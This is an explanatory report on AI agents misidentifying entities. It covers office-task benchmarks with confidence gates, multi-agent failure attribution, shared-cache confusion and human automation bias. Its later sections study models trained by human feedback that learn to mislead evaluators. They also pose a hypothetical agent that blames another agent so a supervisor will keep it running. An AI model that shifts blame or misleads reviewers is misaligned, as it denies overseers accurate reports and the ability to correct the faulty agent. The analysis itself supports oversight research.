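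The test had 60 tasks set in a simulated office with email, calendars, documents, customer records and an issue tracker. Each task included an instruction, a set of tools, and a store of entities with details such as owners, dates and version numbers. Some tasks had one plausible target. Others had several people with similar names, several versions of a document, or several calendar events for the same product launch. A few were ambiguous because nothing singled out one target.

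Suresh Babu and Indukuri ran every task on five models (Amazon's Nova 2 Lite and Nova Premier, Anthropic's Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet, and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B) with six methods, for 1,800 runs, or 300 per method. In four of the methods, they told the agent to choose a target and act. The simplest gave the agent the instruction, the tools and the store. Two others first shortened the list of tools, one to those relevant to the request and the other to those the next step required. The fourth retrieved a list of candidate entities. The last two methods let the agent ask a question or hold off on acting.

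| Method | Completed correctly | Acted on wrong entity | Flagged as ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 74.0% | 26.0% | 0% |
| Only relevant tools | 75.0% | 24.0% | 1.0% |
| Only tools the next step required | 74.3% | 25.7% | 0% |
| Retrieved candidates | 74.0% | 26.0% | 0% |
| Confidence gate | 31.7% | 0% | 68.3% |
| Gate requiring evidence | 26.0% | 0% | 74.0% |

No agent used the wrong tool in any of the 1,800 runs, but four of the six methods acted on the wrong entity about a quarter of the time. A benchmark that scored only tool choice would have given all six methods full marks.

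Retrieving the candidates did not change the total. This is not very surprising, since the direct method already gave the model the whole store. Both methods gave the model every Alex, but it had no rule for deciding whether one of them stood out enough.

### Which tasks went wrong

The average of 26% hides large differences between kinds of task. With the direct method, the agents made these errors:

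| Kind of task | Acted on wrong entity |
|---|---|
| One plausible target | 0% |
| Similar document versions | 0% |
| Similar customer accounts | 0% |
| Near-duplicate records | 0% |
| People or things with similar names | 20% |
| One name used in several systems | 20% |
| Calendar events that depend on time or context | 100% |
| Truly ambiguous | 100% |

The percentages fit a test with eight calendar tasks and five truly ambiguous ones, each run on five models. If so, 40 of the direct method's 78 wrong actions were on calendar tasks, 25 were on truly ambiguous tasks, and 13 were on everything else. The calendar and truly ambiguous tasks, 13 of the 60 in total, would then account for five-sixths of the errors.

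The 25 errors on truly ambiguous tasks result almost entirely from the test's rules. The instructions told the agent to act, and any action on such a task counts as an error. An agent could avoid the error only by disobeying, which happened in two of the 25 runs when the agent saw only relevant tools. These runs show what a system will do if its designers give it no way to ask. In one task, agents told to "delete the old launch plan" deleted one of several old launch plans. The runs don't show that the models failed to notice the ambiguity, because the models had no chance to mention it.

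The calendar result is harder to interpret. In these tasks, agents typically chose the correct tool for moving an event but then moved an internal planning meeting instead of the launch event the user meant. Five models from three companies made forty errors in forty runs. This suggests a systematic cause, because the models would probably have got some of the tasks right if the tasks were merely difficult. The models may share a habit, such as preferring an event whose title resembles the instruction. The tasks may also have been near copies of one another, or the planning meeting may have been a reasonable reading of the request and the answer key too strict. Suresh Babu and Indukuri acknowledge that annotators may disagree about when a reference is clear enough to act on. Asking several people to pick the intended event without seeing the key would help show which explanation is right.

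Choosing the wrong Alex, the study's leading example, is a less frequent failure. All four methods that had to act failed on 20% of tasks with similar names. One of the five models could have produced that rate by failing every such task while the others made no mistakes, so the rate is weak evidence of how often models in general confuse two colleagues. The study also does not specify which releases of Claude Opus and Sonnet it used, and Llama 3.3 dates from 2024.

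According to the study, none of these rates is an estimate for a real office. The agents made no errors when a request had only one plausible target, so the everyday error rate depends mostly on how often requests have several. If nine in ten requests had only one, and the rest resembled the other requests in this test, agents that always acted would choose the wrong entity in about 3% of all requests. Unlike the simulated office, real offices contain stale records and missing details. A real agent may also take several steps, so an early mistake could affect later steps or be noticed in time.

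### The action gate

The two methods that made no wrong-entity errors put a check between choosing a tool and using it. Suresh Babu and Indukuri call this check an action gate. It begins with a list of the entities that the tool requires. Sending an email, for instance, requires a recipient, while a thread and an attachment are optional. For each reference in the instruction, the agent then gathers the plausible candidates and gives each one a score between 0 and 1 for how well it fits. If *s*₁ is the highest score and *s*₂ the second highest, the agent may act only when

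*s*₁ > τ and *s*₁ − *s*₂ > δ

The threshold τ blocks weak matches, and the margin δ blocks matches that score too close to the runner-up. For illustration, this report sets τ to 0.7 and δ to 0.2. If Alex Chen scores 0.90 and Alex Kumar 0.85, both pass the threshold, but the gap is only 0.05, so the agent has to ask. With scores of 0.80 and 0.30, it can send the email. With 0.50 and 0.10, the gap is wide enough, but the best score is below the threshold.

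A radar tracker that makes hard assignments has no such margin, so it kept the likelier pairing of two aircraft at odds of only two to one. An office agent can usually ask someone, whereas the tracker has to decide how to handle the echoes before the next scan.

A stricter version of the gate also required the agent to record its evidence for each choice, such as an email address or a document's owner. The agent completed 78 runs correctly with this version, compared with 95 with the ordinary gate. The ordinary gate had already reduced wrong-entity actions to zero, so recording evidence could not reduce them further. A record could still help someone check an action afterwards, but the experiment did not test this.

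Suresh Babu and Indukuri implemented the gate with structured prompts that told the model to compare candidates, so the scoring rule only loosely describes their experiment. They did not compute calibrated scores or test different values of τ and δ, so their result gives one point on the trade-off between making errors and asking questions. It can't show whether a slightly more permissive gate would have completed many more tasks with only a few errors.

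### What the zero cost

The wrong-entity rate has to be read alongside the number of tasks that the gate stopped, because an agent that refused every request would also have a rate of zero.

The ordinary gate flagged ambiguity in 205 of its 300 runs and completed the other 95 correctly. Only 25 runs, about 8%, were truly ambiguous, and the gate stopped all of them. (The study does not report the 8% directly. It is the difference between the gate's 40.0% "safe success", which includes proper deferrals, and its 31.7% task success.) The other 180 flagged runs, 88% of the 205, had a single correct target in the answer key that the agent could in principle have found.

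Suresh Babu and Indukuri report an over-clarification rate of 0% and suggest that a gate need not add friction to clear requests. But they count a question as unnecessary only if the task had one plausible target. If a user asked for the latest version of a document and the store held three dated versions, asking which one the user meant would not count as unnecessary. The stricter gate never asked about a task with one plausible target, yet it completed only 78 runs, so at most 15 of the 60 tasks can have been of this kind. The 0% does not cover the other 45 or more.

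Some of the 180 deferrals were probably still useful. On tasks with a recoverable answer, the direct method acted on the wrong entity 53 times, 40 of them on calendar tasks, while the gate never did. Over all 300 runs, the gate made 78 fewer wrong actions and 127 fewer right ones than the direct method. The gate made no errors on document versions, customer accounts and near-duplicates, but agents without a gate made none there either.

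The study's two summary scores don't settle which method is better. The gate led to wrong-entity actions in 0% of runs, compared with 26% for acting directly. However, its safe success rate was lower, at 40% compared with 74%, because that score treats a needless question and a wrong deletion as equally bad. If a wrong action is instead *k* times as bad as a question, then over 300 runs acting directly is as bad as asking 78*k* questions, while the gate asks 205. The gate is therefore better when *k* is greater than about 2.6. This assumes that the user answers the question and that the agent then acts correctly, which the experiment did not test, because nobody answered the questions.

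Deleting a document or writing to a customer easily meets the threshold of 2.6, since most people would rather answer three questions than lose a file. Opening the wrong document wastes only a few seconds, so the gate would be a nuisance there. The study sorts its actions into four levels of risk, from reading to deleting, but applies the same gate to all of them.

The zero error rate is also uncertain, because the gate let only 95 actions through. When no errors occur in *n* independent trials, the 95% upper confidence limit on the true rate is about 3/*n*, or about 3% here. The real limit is higher because the same tasks were repeated with five models, so the trials were not independent.

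The comparison also changes two things at once, because only the gated agents had permission to ask and instructions to compare the candidates. Suresh Babu and Indukuri acknowledge that different prompts might have made the ungated agents safer. A fairer baseline would add one sentence to the direct method, telling the agent that it may ask if it is unsure who or what the user means. If that sentence prevented most of the 78 wrong actions and preserved most of the 222 correct ones, it would be a better remedy than the gate.

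## Can an AI assistant say reliably which agent did what?

If an AI assistant working alone in an office emails the wrong Alex, it is clear which agent made the mistake, but when several agents share the work, someone has to find out. A person who supervises dozens of software agents can't read all their logs and may rely on another model's summary of them. If the summary names the wrong agent, the supervisor may correct or switch off one that was working properly and leave the faulty one running.

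### A six-step log

Suppose a port authority has four software agents find a berth for the *Corvina*, whose hull reaches 11.6 metres below the waterline. This invented log records their work:

| Step | Agent | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | planner | Asks survey-1 for the ship's draught and survey-2 for the depth at berth 4 |
| 2 | survey-1 | Saves "draught 11.6 m" to the shared notes |
| 3 | survey-2 | Opens a chart that gives 11.2 m, then saves "depth 12.1 m" to the shared notes |
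| 4 | survey-1 | Reads the shared notes and tells planner, "Draught 11.6 m, depth 12.1 m" |
| 5 | planner | Tells booking, "survey-1 confirms 12.1 m. Take berth 4" |
| 6 | booking | Reserves berth 4 for the *Corvina* |

The berth is too shallow, so the ship will run aground. Only survey-2 misread the chart, but the wrong depth appears under three agents' names. The shared notes don't record which agent entered each value, so at step 4 survey-1 passes on another agent's figure as its own. The planner then quotes survey-1 as the source. A summary blaming survey-1 for the misreading would be a misbinding, but a reader who checked step 5 would find support for it. The names "survey-1" and "survey-2" also differ by only one character. The handoff at step 5 makes the question "Who put the *Corvina* at berth 4?" ambiguous, because it could refer to the agent that chose the berth or the one that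 reserved it.

Memory systems for group conversations face a similar problem. *SpeakerMem-R1* (2026) treats who supplied a piece of information and whom it concerns as separate questions. *Stale, Misattributed, or Late* (2026) put 13,435 facts from ten conversations into one store and retrieved facts from it to answer questions. When a question concerned a speaker who shared a name with someone else, 54.3% of the resulting prompts contained a fact from another speaker's conversation. The speakers were people in dialogues, not software agents, and a model can ignore a stray fact in its prompt. But a company that runs many teams of agents, each with its own "planner", would create the same conditions.

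### Who acted and who caused the failure

Most logs record the author of each step, so a simple program can establish that the agent survey-2 wrote the entry at step 3. Without those names, the task is very hard. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (2026) describes a method that plants a faint statistical pattern in each agent's choice of words, which an auditor with the right key can detect. *Auditable Agents* (2026) reports that this method attributed text to the right agent 21.5% to 24.5% of the time when all names were removed. The methods it was compared with were right at most 4.2% of the time.

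Deciding which agent caused a failure is a different task, because it requires a judgement about what would have happened otherwise. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, gave the standard definition. Let *Z* = 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. An action by agent *i* at step *t* is a *decisive error* if

*Z*(original run) = 1 and *Z*(run with that action corrected) = 0

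where the later steps continue from the corrected action. If several actions qualify, the earliest counts as the cause. In the port's log, that is survey-2's entry at step 3.

A model can blame the wrong agent without any misbinding. It might attribute each step to the right agent and still wrongly conclude that the planner was at fault for not checking the depth. The accuracy figures that follow measure how well models assign blame, so the error rates are not rates of misbinding.

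### The Who&When study

Zhang and colleagues built a dataset, Who&When, from 184 failed runs by 127 multi-agent systems. An algorithm assembled most of the systems, and their logs have at most ten steps. The other logs come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed system, and have up to 130 steps. Three experts identified the agent responsible for the failure and the decisive step in each log. They spent about 84 hours, or 27 minutes a log, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their initial judgements. They settled their disagreements by discussion.

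The researchers then had GPT-4o do the same job in three ways. It read the whole log at once, or it read one step at a time until it found a mistake, or it repeatedly chose which half of the remaining log contained the error. These averages give equal weight to the two kinds of system, and to runs in which the model did or did not know the correct answer to the original task:

| Method | Right agent | Right step |
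|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| One step at a time | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Halving the log | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |

The best score for identifying steps was less than three points above guessing. The best score for agents was much better, but random guessing is a weak comparison because the web-browsing agent in the hand-designed system made decisive errors most often, so a model could have beaten chance by blaming it every time. All three methods did identify that agent as the one most often at fault across all the logs. That could help a developer decide which agent to improve, but a supervisor couldn't use it to identify which agent failed in a particular run.

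### Better scores since

Newer models and methods do much better. In *CoLFA*, Luo, Ling and Fang (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 on the same 184 logs, giving it the correct answer to each task. Their own method starts from the final result and follows handoffs and repeated values back to the steps that contributed to it. The model is given those steps in detail and the rest in outline. In *DeFA*, Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) have a model map which steps used information from which earlier ones, then trace how a suspected error spread.

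In one of their examples, a web-browsing agent retrieved a correct table of films at step 12, another agent overlooked *Demon Slayer* when comparing two rankings at step 16, and the wrong count appeared in the answer at step 19. The map helps by tracing the wrong count back to step 16, which shows that the agent that retrieved the table didn't cause the error.

| Logs | Model and method | Right agent | Right step |
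|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | Claude Sonnet 5.5, whole log (Luo and colleagues) | 65.8% | 28.3% |
| Who&When | Claude Sonnet 5.5, CoLFA (Luo and colleagues) | 69.6% | 46.2% |
| Who&When | GLM-5.2, DeFA (Deng and colleagues) | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| LongRCA, 156 steps on average | GLM-5.3-Flash, CoLFA (Luo and colleagues) | 52.3% | 23.6% |
| Who&When Pro, planted errors | GLM-5.2, DeFA (Deng and colleagues) | 85.4% | 80.3% |

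Both methods take the agent's name from the record of the step they select, so picking the right step always gives the right agent. DeFA's scores on Who&When therefore mean that it picked the right step in 53% of runs, the wrong step but the right agent in another 20%, and the wrong agent in the remaining 28%.

Long logs remain difficult. With the whole log in its prompt, Claude Sonnet 5.5 found the exact step in 40% of the short logs but in only two of the 58 logs (3%) from the hand-designed system, which average 52 steps. GPT-4o did about as badly on those long logs in 2025. CoLFA raised Sonnet's score on them to 33%, so accuracy depends heavily on how the log is presented.

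When GLM-5.2 read the whole log at once, 35% of its wrong answers were off by exactly one step, compared with 9% of DeFA's. In some of these cases, GLM-5.2 may have found the right passage but miscounted its step number. A supervisor who looked up that number could then find another agent's action, which would turn a correct judgement into a misbinding.

### Planted errors are easier to find

The highest scores come from Who&When Pro, a set of 12,326 failed runs. According to *ReCast* (2026), the dataset's makers took successful runs, inserted an error at one step, and kept the runs that then failed. The cause of each failure is therefore known without experts having to agree on it. But planted errors can stand out in ways that natural ones don't. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a small program to rank the steps of a log by their wording. The program found the right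 step in 90.9% of runs with planted errors but in only 27.1% of natural failures from another dataset, even though it was trained separately on each dataset.

In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) found that in a part of Who&When Pro based on a text game, the makers' procedure left no written reasoning after the planted error. Blaming the last step that contained reasoning was therefore right in 310 of 311 runs, regardless of the reasoning's content. Models that Xu and Gao trained on these runs scored almost 100%, but their scores fell by between 31 and 99 percentage points when reasoning was added after the error. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which had no such training, lost at most nine points.

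This is a serious problem for programs trained on planted errors, but less so for DeFA, which uses a general model that wasn't trained on them. DeFA's 80.3% could still be partly due to errors that stand out. For a supervisor, scores on natural failures are a better guide to how well such a tool will handle real ones.

### When experts disagree about the cause

Labels for natural failures have a weakness too, because experts can disagree about which steps were faulty. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts independently marked the faulty steps in 289 logs. They differed in up to about 60% of cases, often because they had different ideas of how the agents should have done the task, such as whether to search the web first or write code. In the port's log, one expert might blame survey-2 for misreading the chart. Another might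 blame the planner for booking a berth on an unchecked figure, since correcting either action would keep the ship afloat.

In and colleagues argue that the low scores in earlier studies come mainly from allowing a single right answer. When they asked models several times, the range of answers closely matched the range of expert views. But allowing several guesses and accepting several answers also makes a test easier. *DoVer* (2025) offers a rough check because it separated 15 cases with a certain cause from 14 with an uncertain one. GPT-5 found the labelled step in 53% of the certain cases and 7% of the uncertain ones. Ambiguity therefore explains many of the apparent errors, but on this small sample GPT-5 was still wrong nearly half the time when the cause was clear.

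Experts have no such reason to disagree about who wrote step 3, so a report could state that as a fact and present the blame as a judgement.

### When an agent takes its partner's task for its own

A supervisor could ask an agent what its instructions were instead of reading the log. In *Mine or Yours?*, Xu (2026) tested whether an agent can still answer correctly after being linked to another agent's memory. A language model's *cache* stores the keys and values that attention computes for the text the model has read. Some multi-agent systems now let one model read another's cache directly, instead of sending text.

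Xu gave two copies of the same model a private card each for choosing a delivery service. In one example, the card for Lambda, the partner, sets fastest delivery as its priority, and the card for Theta, the receiver, sets highest reliability. Only Lambda's card mentions a $6 surcharge on Thursdays. Theta could then read Lambda's cache as well as its own, and had to answer which priority it had received at the start. The share of attention that went to the partner's cache was

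share = *wZ*(partner) / (*Z*(own) + *wZ*(partner))

where *Z* measures how strongly each cache matches what the model is looking for, and *w* is a weight that Xu set. If both caches match equally well, the partner's gets half the attention at equal weight (*w* = 1) and two-thirds at double weight (*w* = 2). These are the percentages of answers in which the receiver gave its partner's priority as its own:

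| How the partner's information arrived | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No link | 0% | 0% |
| Cache, equal weight | 49.3% | 49.1% |
| Cache, double weight | 95.8% | 85.1% |
| Cache moved in front, equal weight | 5.0% | 43.4% |
| Signed text message | 0% | 0% |
| Unsigned text message | 14.6% | 0% |

In the first two cache conditions, the partner's cache occupied the same positions as the receiver's own. The receiver always gave the right surcharge, so the information arrived intact. But in about half the answers at equal weight, it mixed up whose priority was whose, even though the partner's name was in the cache.

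Both cards also state the priority of a third character, Robin, who takes no part in the task. In the main experiment, the cards agree about Robin's priority, which differs from those of both agents. A receiver that was merely confused could name Robin's priority, so this control distinguishes general confusion from adopting the partner's assignment. In further runs, Xu made the two cards disagree about Robin. The receiver then gave the version on its partner's card in 49.9% of answers with Qwen and 48.5% with Llama, and never did so without the link.

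The receiver was therefore just as likely to mix up a fact about a bystander as one about itself. It failed to keep the contents of the two cards apart, rather than having special difficulty with its own identity. When the disputed line is about the receiver, this failure looks like confusion of self and partner. Xu also found that some priorities tended to win whichever agent held them. Because each priority belonged to the receiver as often as to the partner, a model that ignored ownership would be wrong about half the time, as the receiver was at equal weight.

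Moving the partner's cache in front of the receiver's own nearly eliminated the error in Qwen but barely reduced it in Llama. Even in Qwen, the receiver did not get better at naming its partner's priority, and it named both priorities correctly in only 11% of cases. Asking the receiver whether somebody had inserted another participant's memory did not help either. At double weight, Qwen answered yes 96.1% of the time when the memory was its partner's and 93.9% of the time when it was a copy of its own.

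The experiment used two small models, one kind of invented task, and a custom link that Xu built. Most assistants that summarise logs read text. No receiver claimed a signed text message as its own, although the message contained only a short reflection by the partner, not its whole card. The result is a warning about systems that share caches, not an estimate of how often ordinary agents misreport their instructions.

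Models can also lose track of sources in ordinary conversation. In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), six models almost perfectly recognised content they had generated when the task put little demand on memory. After a delay, they did somewhat better on content from outside than on their own.

### Agents that drift into each other's roles

An agent can also start to behave like its partner, which Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) call *echoing*. In *Echoing*, they tested pairs of agents in negotiations over hotel bookings, car sales and supply contracts, and in medical consultations. In one conversation, the customer's agent began to talk like the hotel's agent and proposed a package, which the hotel's agent accepted.

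Echoing is role drift and need not involve misbinding. A log that lists the customer's agent as proposing the package is correct, however odd the proposal. But a model that later identifies the sender by how the message sounds could attribute the proposal to the hotel.

In more than 2,500 conversations, echoing rates ranged from 5% to 70% depending on the model and the setting. Models that reasoned before answering averaged 32.8%, compared with 37.7% for the others, and more reasoning made almost no difference. Echoing usually began after seven or more turns. GPT-4o scored the conversations and agreed with human reviewers on 91% of a sample of 150. About 93% of the conversations ended in a completed deal, and the researchers looked for echoing only in those, so checking whether the hotel room had been booked would not have revealed the problem. Requiring structured responses at selected points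 reduced echoing to 9%. The agents tested date from 2025 or earlier, so current rates may differ.

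## Why do the people in charge fail to notice?

A supervisor who reads that survey-1 misread the chart has little reason to doubt it, since survey-1 exists and somebody did misread the chart. Supervisors miss errors like this for four main reasons. The facts in the report are real and fit together. Supervisors usually can't see the evidence that linked those facts to an entity. People interpret later information based on the first identification, and they can mistake several people repeating one source for independent confirmation.

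### Familiar facts with the wrong name

When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, most people answer "two", although the Ark was Noah's. Psychologists call this the Moses illusion. *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (Speckmann and Unkelbach, 2020) gave people 40 trivia questions, half of which contained a wrong name or term. It warned participants that some questions might be unanswerable and offered that as a choice every time. In the first experiment, 98 students still answered 49% of the altered questions as if nothing were wrong. The second experiment also tested whether its 200 participants knew the right names. The rate was 52% even when counting only the questions for which they did.

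Paying students for accuracy helped only a little. When they gained 30 cents for each right answer and lost 30 cents for each wrong one, they fell for an average of 8.1 of the 20 altered questions, compared with 9.6 without the incentive.

The substitute's resemblance to the original matters more. In earlier experiments that Speckmann and Unkelbach review, the illusion disappeared when the question named Nixon instead of Moses. One explanation is that people compare only part of a sentence with what they remember, and accept it if the match is close enough. Misbinding usually confuses things of the same kind, such as two ships, so the match will often be close enough. These participants could at least have noticed the error from memory, but a harbour master can't, because he doesn't know in advance which ship is on fire.

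### After the first identification

One officer aboard the *Vincennes* suggested that the aircraft might be a commercial airliner. According to Admiral Crowe's endorsement of the U.S. Department of Defense inquiry, nobody else in the control room disputed the F-14 label. Crowe listed the facts that he thought had left Captain Rogers little choice, including that the aircraft had taken off from a military airfield, was heading for the ship, and had not answered warnings.

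Each of these was also true of the airliner. Evidence supports one identity over another only to the extent that it is more likely if the first is correct. Some of the warnings addressed an "Iranian F-14", so the misidentification may have helped cause the silence that then seemed to confirm it.

The ship's computer had the correct altitude throughout, but Rogers had several reasons to rely on the spoken reports instead. Crowe wrote that a commander in battle cannot double-check every piece of data and has to rely on his team. The aircraft was approaching at five to six miles a minute, which left Rogers less than five minutes to decide. The wrong identity was also easier to see than the correct altitude, because the label "F-14" was on the large shared display, whereas officers had to look elsewhere to learn whether the aircraft was climbing. Crowe recommended exploring a way to show "ascending"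 or "descending" on the large display.

Expectations can also change what people remember. Mosier, Skitka and Heers put airline pilots through simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. When the pilots later explained their decisions, they tended to "remember" expected cues that had not been there.

### Four voices, perhaps one source

Three other crew members supported the coordinator's report that the aircraft was descending. Crowe added that it was unclear whether they had reached this conclusion independently.

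Independent reports justify much more confidence than repeated ones. Suppose a report of a descent is three times as likely when an aircraft is descending as when it is climbing. Starting from even odds, one report makes a descent 75% likely. Four independent reports multiply the odds by 3⁴ = 81 and make it 99% likely. The captain also hears four reports if three people are only repeating the first, but then the probability should stay at 75%.

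Written sources can create the same false corroboration. *sciwrite-lint* (2026), which describes a tool for checking scientific papers, cites an analysis of how misprints spread through reference lists, which concluded that authors copied 70–90% of their citations from other lists without reading the original. Another study found the same fabricated citation in 16 papers. *SemanticCite* (2025) lists findings credited to the wrong study among the common citation errors, and gives an average error rate of 25% in prestigious science journals. That figure covers all citation errors, so the rate of misbinding must be lower.

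For the same reason, a second AI assistant is a weak check on the first if both read the same misfiled record. The second would have to go back to the radio call itself to confirm which ship is on fire.

### Automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's output and to discount information that contradicts it. It leads to errors of commission, where people follow bad advice, and errors of omission, where they miss a problem the system didn't flag. A misbound report can cause both at once. For example, the harbour master sends the fire tug to the *Halden*, which doesn't need it, and sends none to the *Corvina*.

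Much of the early evidence comes from simulated flying. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who had a computer aid with people who had none. The aid, which was very reliable but imperfect, monitored the aircraft and recommended decisions. According to Aviation Today (2000), the participants were 80 student volunteers, half of them with the aid. Those without it performed better overall. *Automation*, a summary of this research, adds that the aid modestly improved performance when it made no error. An aid's value therefore depends on how often it fails and how people respond when it does.

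Later results are mixed. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence was much weaker when experts did realistic versions of their own work. Some of the bias may therefore occur because people make little effort when they have no reason to check.

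Effort seems to affect whether people correct an AI system's mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed labels suggested by an AI system. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra work, or when they had a more favourable view of AI.

### How often do people catch errors in AI output?

Experts can miss most of the errors even when doing realistic work. PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a 2025 study in which Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies. Four of the replies contained errors. Epocrates reports that 13 to 15 of the doctors failed to deal adequately with the errors, and Medical Economics reports that all but one sent at least one reply that contained an error. The sample was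 small and the messages were simulated.

Whether overseers notice an AI's errors depends heavily on what they can see besides its answer. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, asked 162 people to check facts that an AI system had supposedly extracted from three articles about wildlife. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could open the whole article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and a third saw only an explanation written by a language model.

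| What people could see | Seconds per answer | Judged correctly | Accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 45.8 | 85.7% | 71.5% | about 26% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 | 83.1% | 64.7% | about 19% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | 86.5% | about 60% |

The last column is calculated from the two before it, assuming exactly 30% of the answers in each group were wrong. The differences in overall accuracy were small enough to be due to chance, so overall accuracy doesn't show how many errors the third group missed. Someone who accepted every answer would have scored 70%. All three groups were about equally confident in their judgements.

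A fair checker would probably have produced a better result than the AI explanations did. Irons and colleagues told participants that a different AI would check each answer, but they had instructed the model to justify the answer. Their experiment therefore shows what happens when people mistake a justification for a check, much as some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag outdated records.

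Citations can also raise trust without making an answer more reliable. *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) reports an experiment with 4,927 American adults, in which reference links increased trust in AI-written search results whether or not the links were valid. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) attached zero, one or five citations to a chatbot's answers and found that citations raised trust even when they were random. People who checked the citations reported less trust, though they may have checked because they were already suspicious.

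None of these experiments with AI output isolates wrong-entity errors. The wrong answers in the study by Irons and colleagues included Alberta as the location of research done in Scotland, and drones instead of camera traps. A reader can reject such an answer if nothing in the article matches it. A fact attached to the wrong entity would still appear in the article, so people might miss the error more often. The Moses experiments do isolate a wrong name, but they tested general knowledge, with no AI and no source to check.

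### When approval becomes the training signal

The people who judge reports can also shape the models that write them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, a second model called the *reward model* learns to predict those ratings, and training adjusts the first model to get higher predicted ratings. If raters don't check which entity each fact is about, they will rate a misbound report as highly as a correct one. This removes a pressure against misbinding but doesn't by itself reward it.

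That pressure arises when raters prefer a definite answer to an honest admission of doubt. Suppose a log leaves some doubt about which ship is on fire. The model can name the likelier ship and be wrong with probability *m*, or it can report that the log doesn't settle the question. Let raters notice a wrong ship with probability *q* and approve every other definite report, and let *h* be the rate at which they approve the report of doubt. Training then favours naming a ship when

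1 − *mq* > *h*

If *m* is 0.2 and *h* is 0.85, this holds whenever raters catch fewer than 75% of the wrong ships. These values are invented, but 75% is a demanding standard. In the study of patient messages, only a quarter to a third of the doctors dealt adequately with the errors.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested the wider concern that training on approval makes errors harder to spot. They trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. For the reading task, they used two reward models. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed two simple tests, as a stand-in for human approval. The 35 evaluators for the reading task could see the passage and the model's argument, and had three minutes to decide which of two answers was right. Ten programmers had ten minutes to evaluate each program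 and could run their own tests.

| Task | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely increased how often the outputs were correct. The evaluators had not become lazier, since they used their full three minutes on the reading task and spent slightly longer on the programs. The trained models invented more convincing evidence and wrote incorrect programs that passed the evaluators' own tests.

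A later examination of the code greatly weakened this result. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the reward model never saw the passage the questions were about. The training program also cut the passages so short that about 86–88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer. They repaired one of the three settings, the reading task with the general reward model, by supplying the full text and using a newer model. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas before it had fallen as reward increased. They did not repeat the human study or repair the other two settings.

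Wen and colleagues replied that limited information is realistic, because human raters often can't read everything. This defence partly holds for misbinding, since a rater who sees only a summary can't tell which ship a fact belongs to. But when Chandna and colleagues withheld the missing information again and kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance instead of falling as the reward rose. Raters without the evidence may therefore fail to teach a model to be right without teaching it to mislead. Neither study counted identity errors, so the claim that approval affects misbinding has not been tested directly.

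### Honest misbinding and deception

Suppose survey-2, the agent that misread the chart, writes the summary and blames survey-1. It may have lost track of which agent made which entry, which would be an honest misbinding. Or it may have tracked the entries correctly and named survey-1 so that the supervisor would leave survey-2 running, which would be deception. The sentence in the summary is the same either way, and if both explanations make it equally likely, reading it gives no reason to favour either.

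Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, treats false statements by AI systems as unintentional errors, unlike deliberate human deception. That is a reasonable starting assumption about how a mixed-up name came about, but the supervisor can't test it by rereading the sentence.

A pattern across many reports would be better evidence. Honest confusion between two agents should sometimes hurt the one writing the summary and sometimes help it. If survey-2's mistakes nearly always moved blame away from survey-2, confusion alone would be a poor explanation. But the supervisor would need to know who was at fault in each case, and training that rewarded flattering accounts could also produce a one-sided pattern.

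Looking inside the model does not easily settle the question either. In the experiments with lists of obligations, some models' activations contained the right pairing even when their answers were wrong. A model can therefore have the correct information and fail to use it without any intent to mislead. Wen and colleagues also tried a probe that scored 99.3%, where guessing scores 50%, at detecting deliberately flawed programs from a model trained to write them. On their own model, which nobody had trained to mislead, the probe did little better than guessing.

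In both cases, the supervisor first has to find out which agent misread the chart. In the longer term, recording who wrote each entry would help an honest agent, but a deceptive agent should not write the account of its own work.

### Is checking affordable?

People may miss these errors because checking is laborious, but a report could make it easier. If it gives each ship's registration number and links each claim to the original radio call, the harbour master only has to compare two numbers, without reading the whole log or understanding how the model works.

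*Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which explanations reduced over-reliance when checking an AI's answer was easier than doing the task alone. In the study by Irons and colleagues, people who saw three relevant paragraphs were faster than those who saw the whole article, and apparently missed no more errors. Human review can also work well in practice. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%.

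But in the same review, editing each AI-generated draft took an average of 4.5 minutes in simulation. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports, from an analysis of 146,000 conversations between patients and doctors, that editing AI drafts may take doctors longer than writing the replies themselves. These figures cover every kind of correction. Comparing identifiers should be much quicker, but none of these studies measured how long that takes or how many misbindings it catches.

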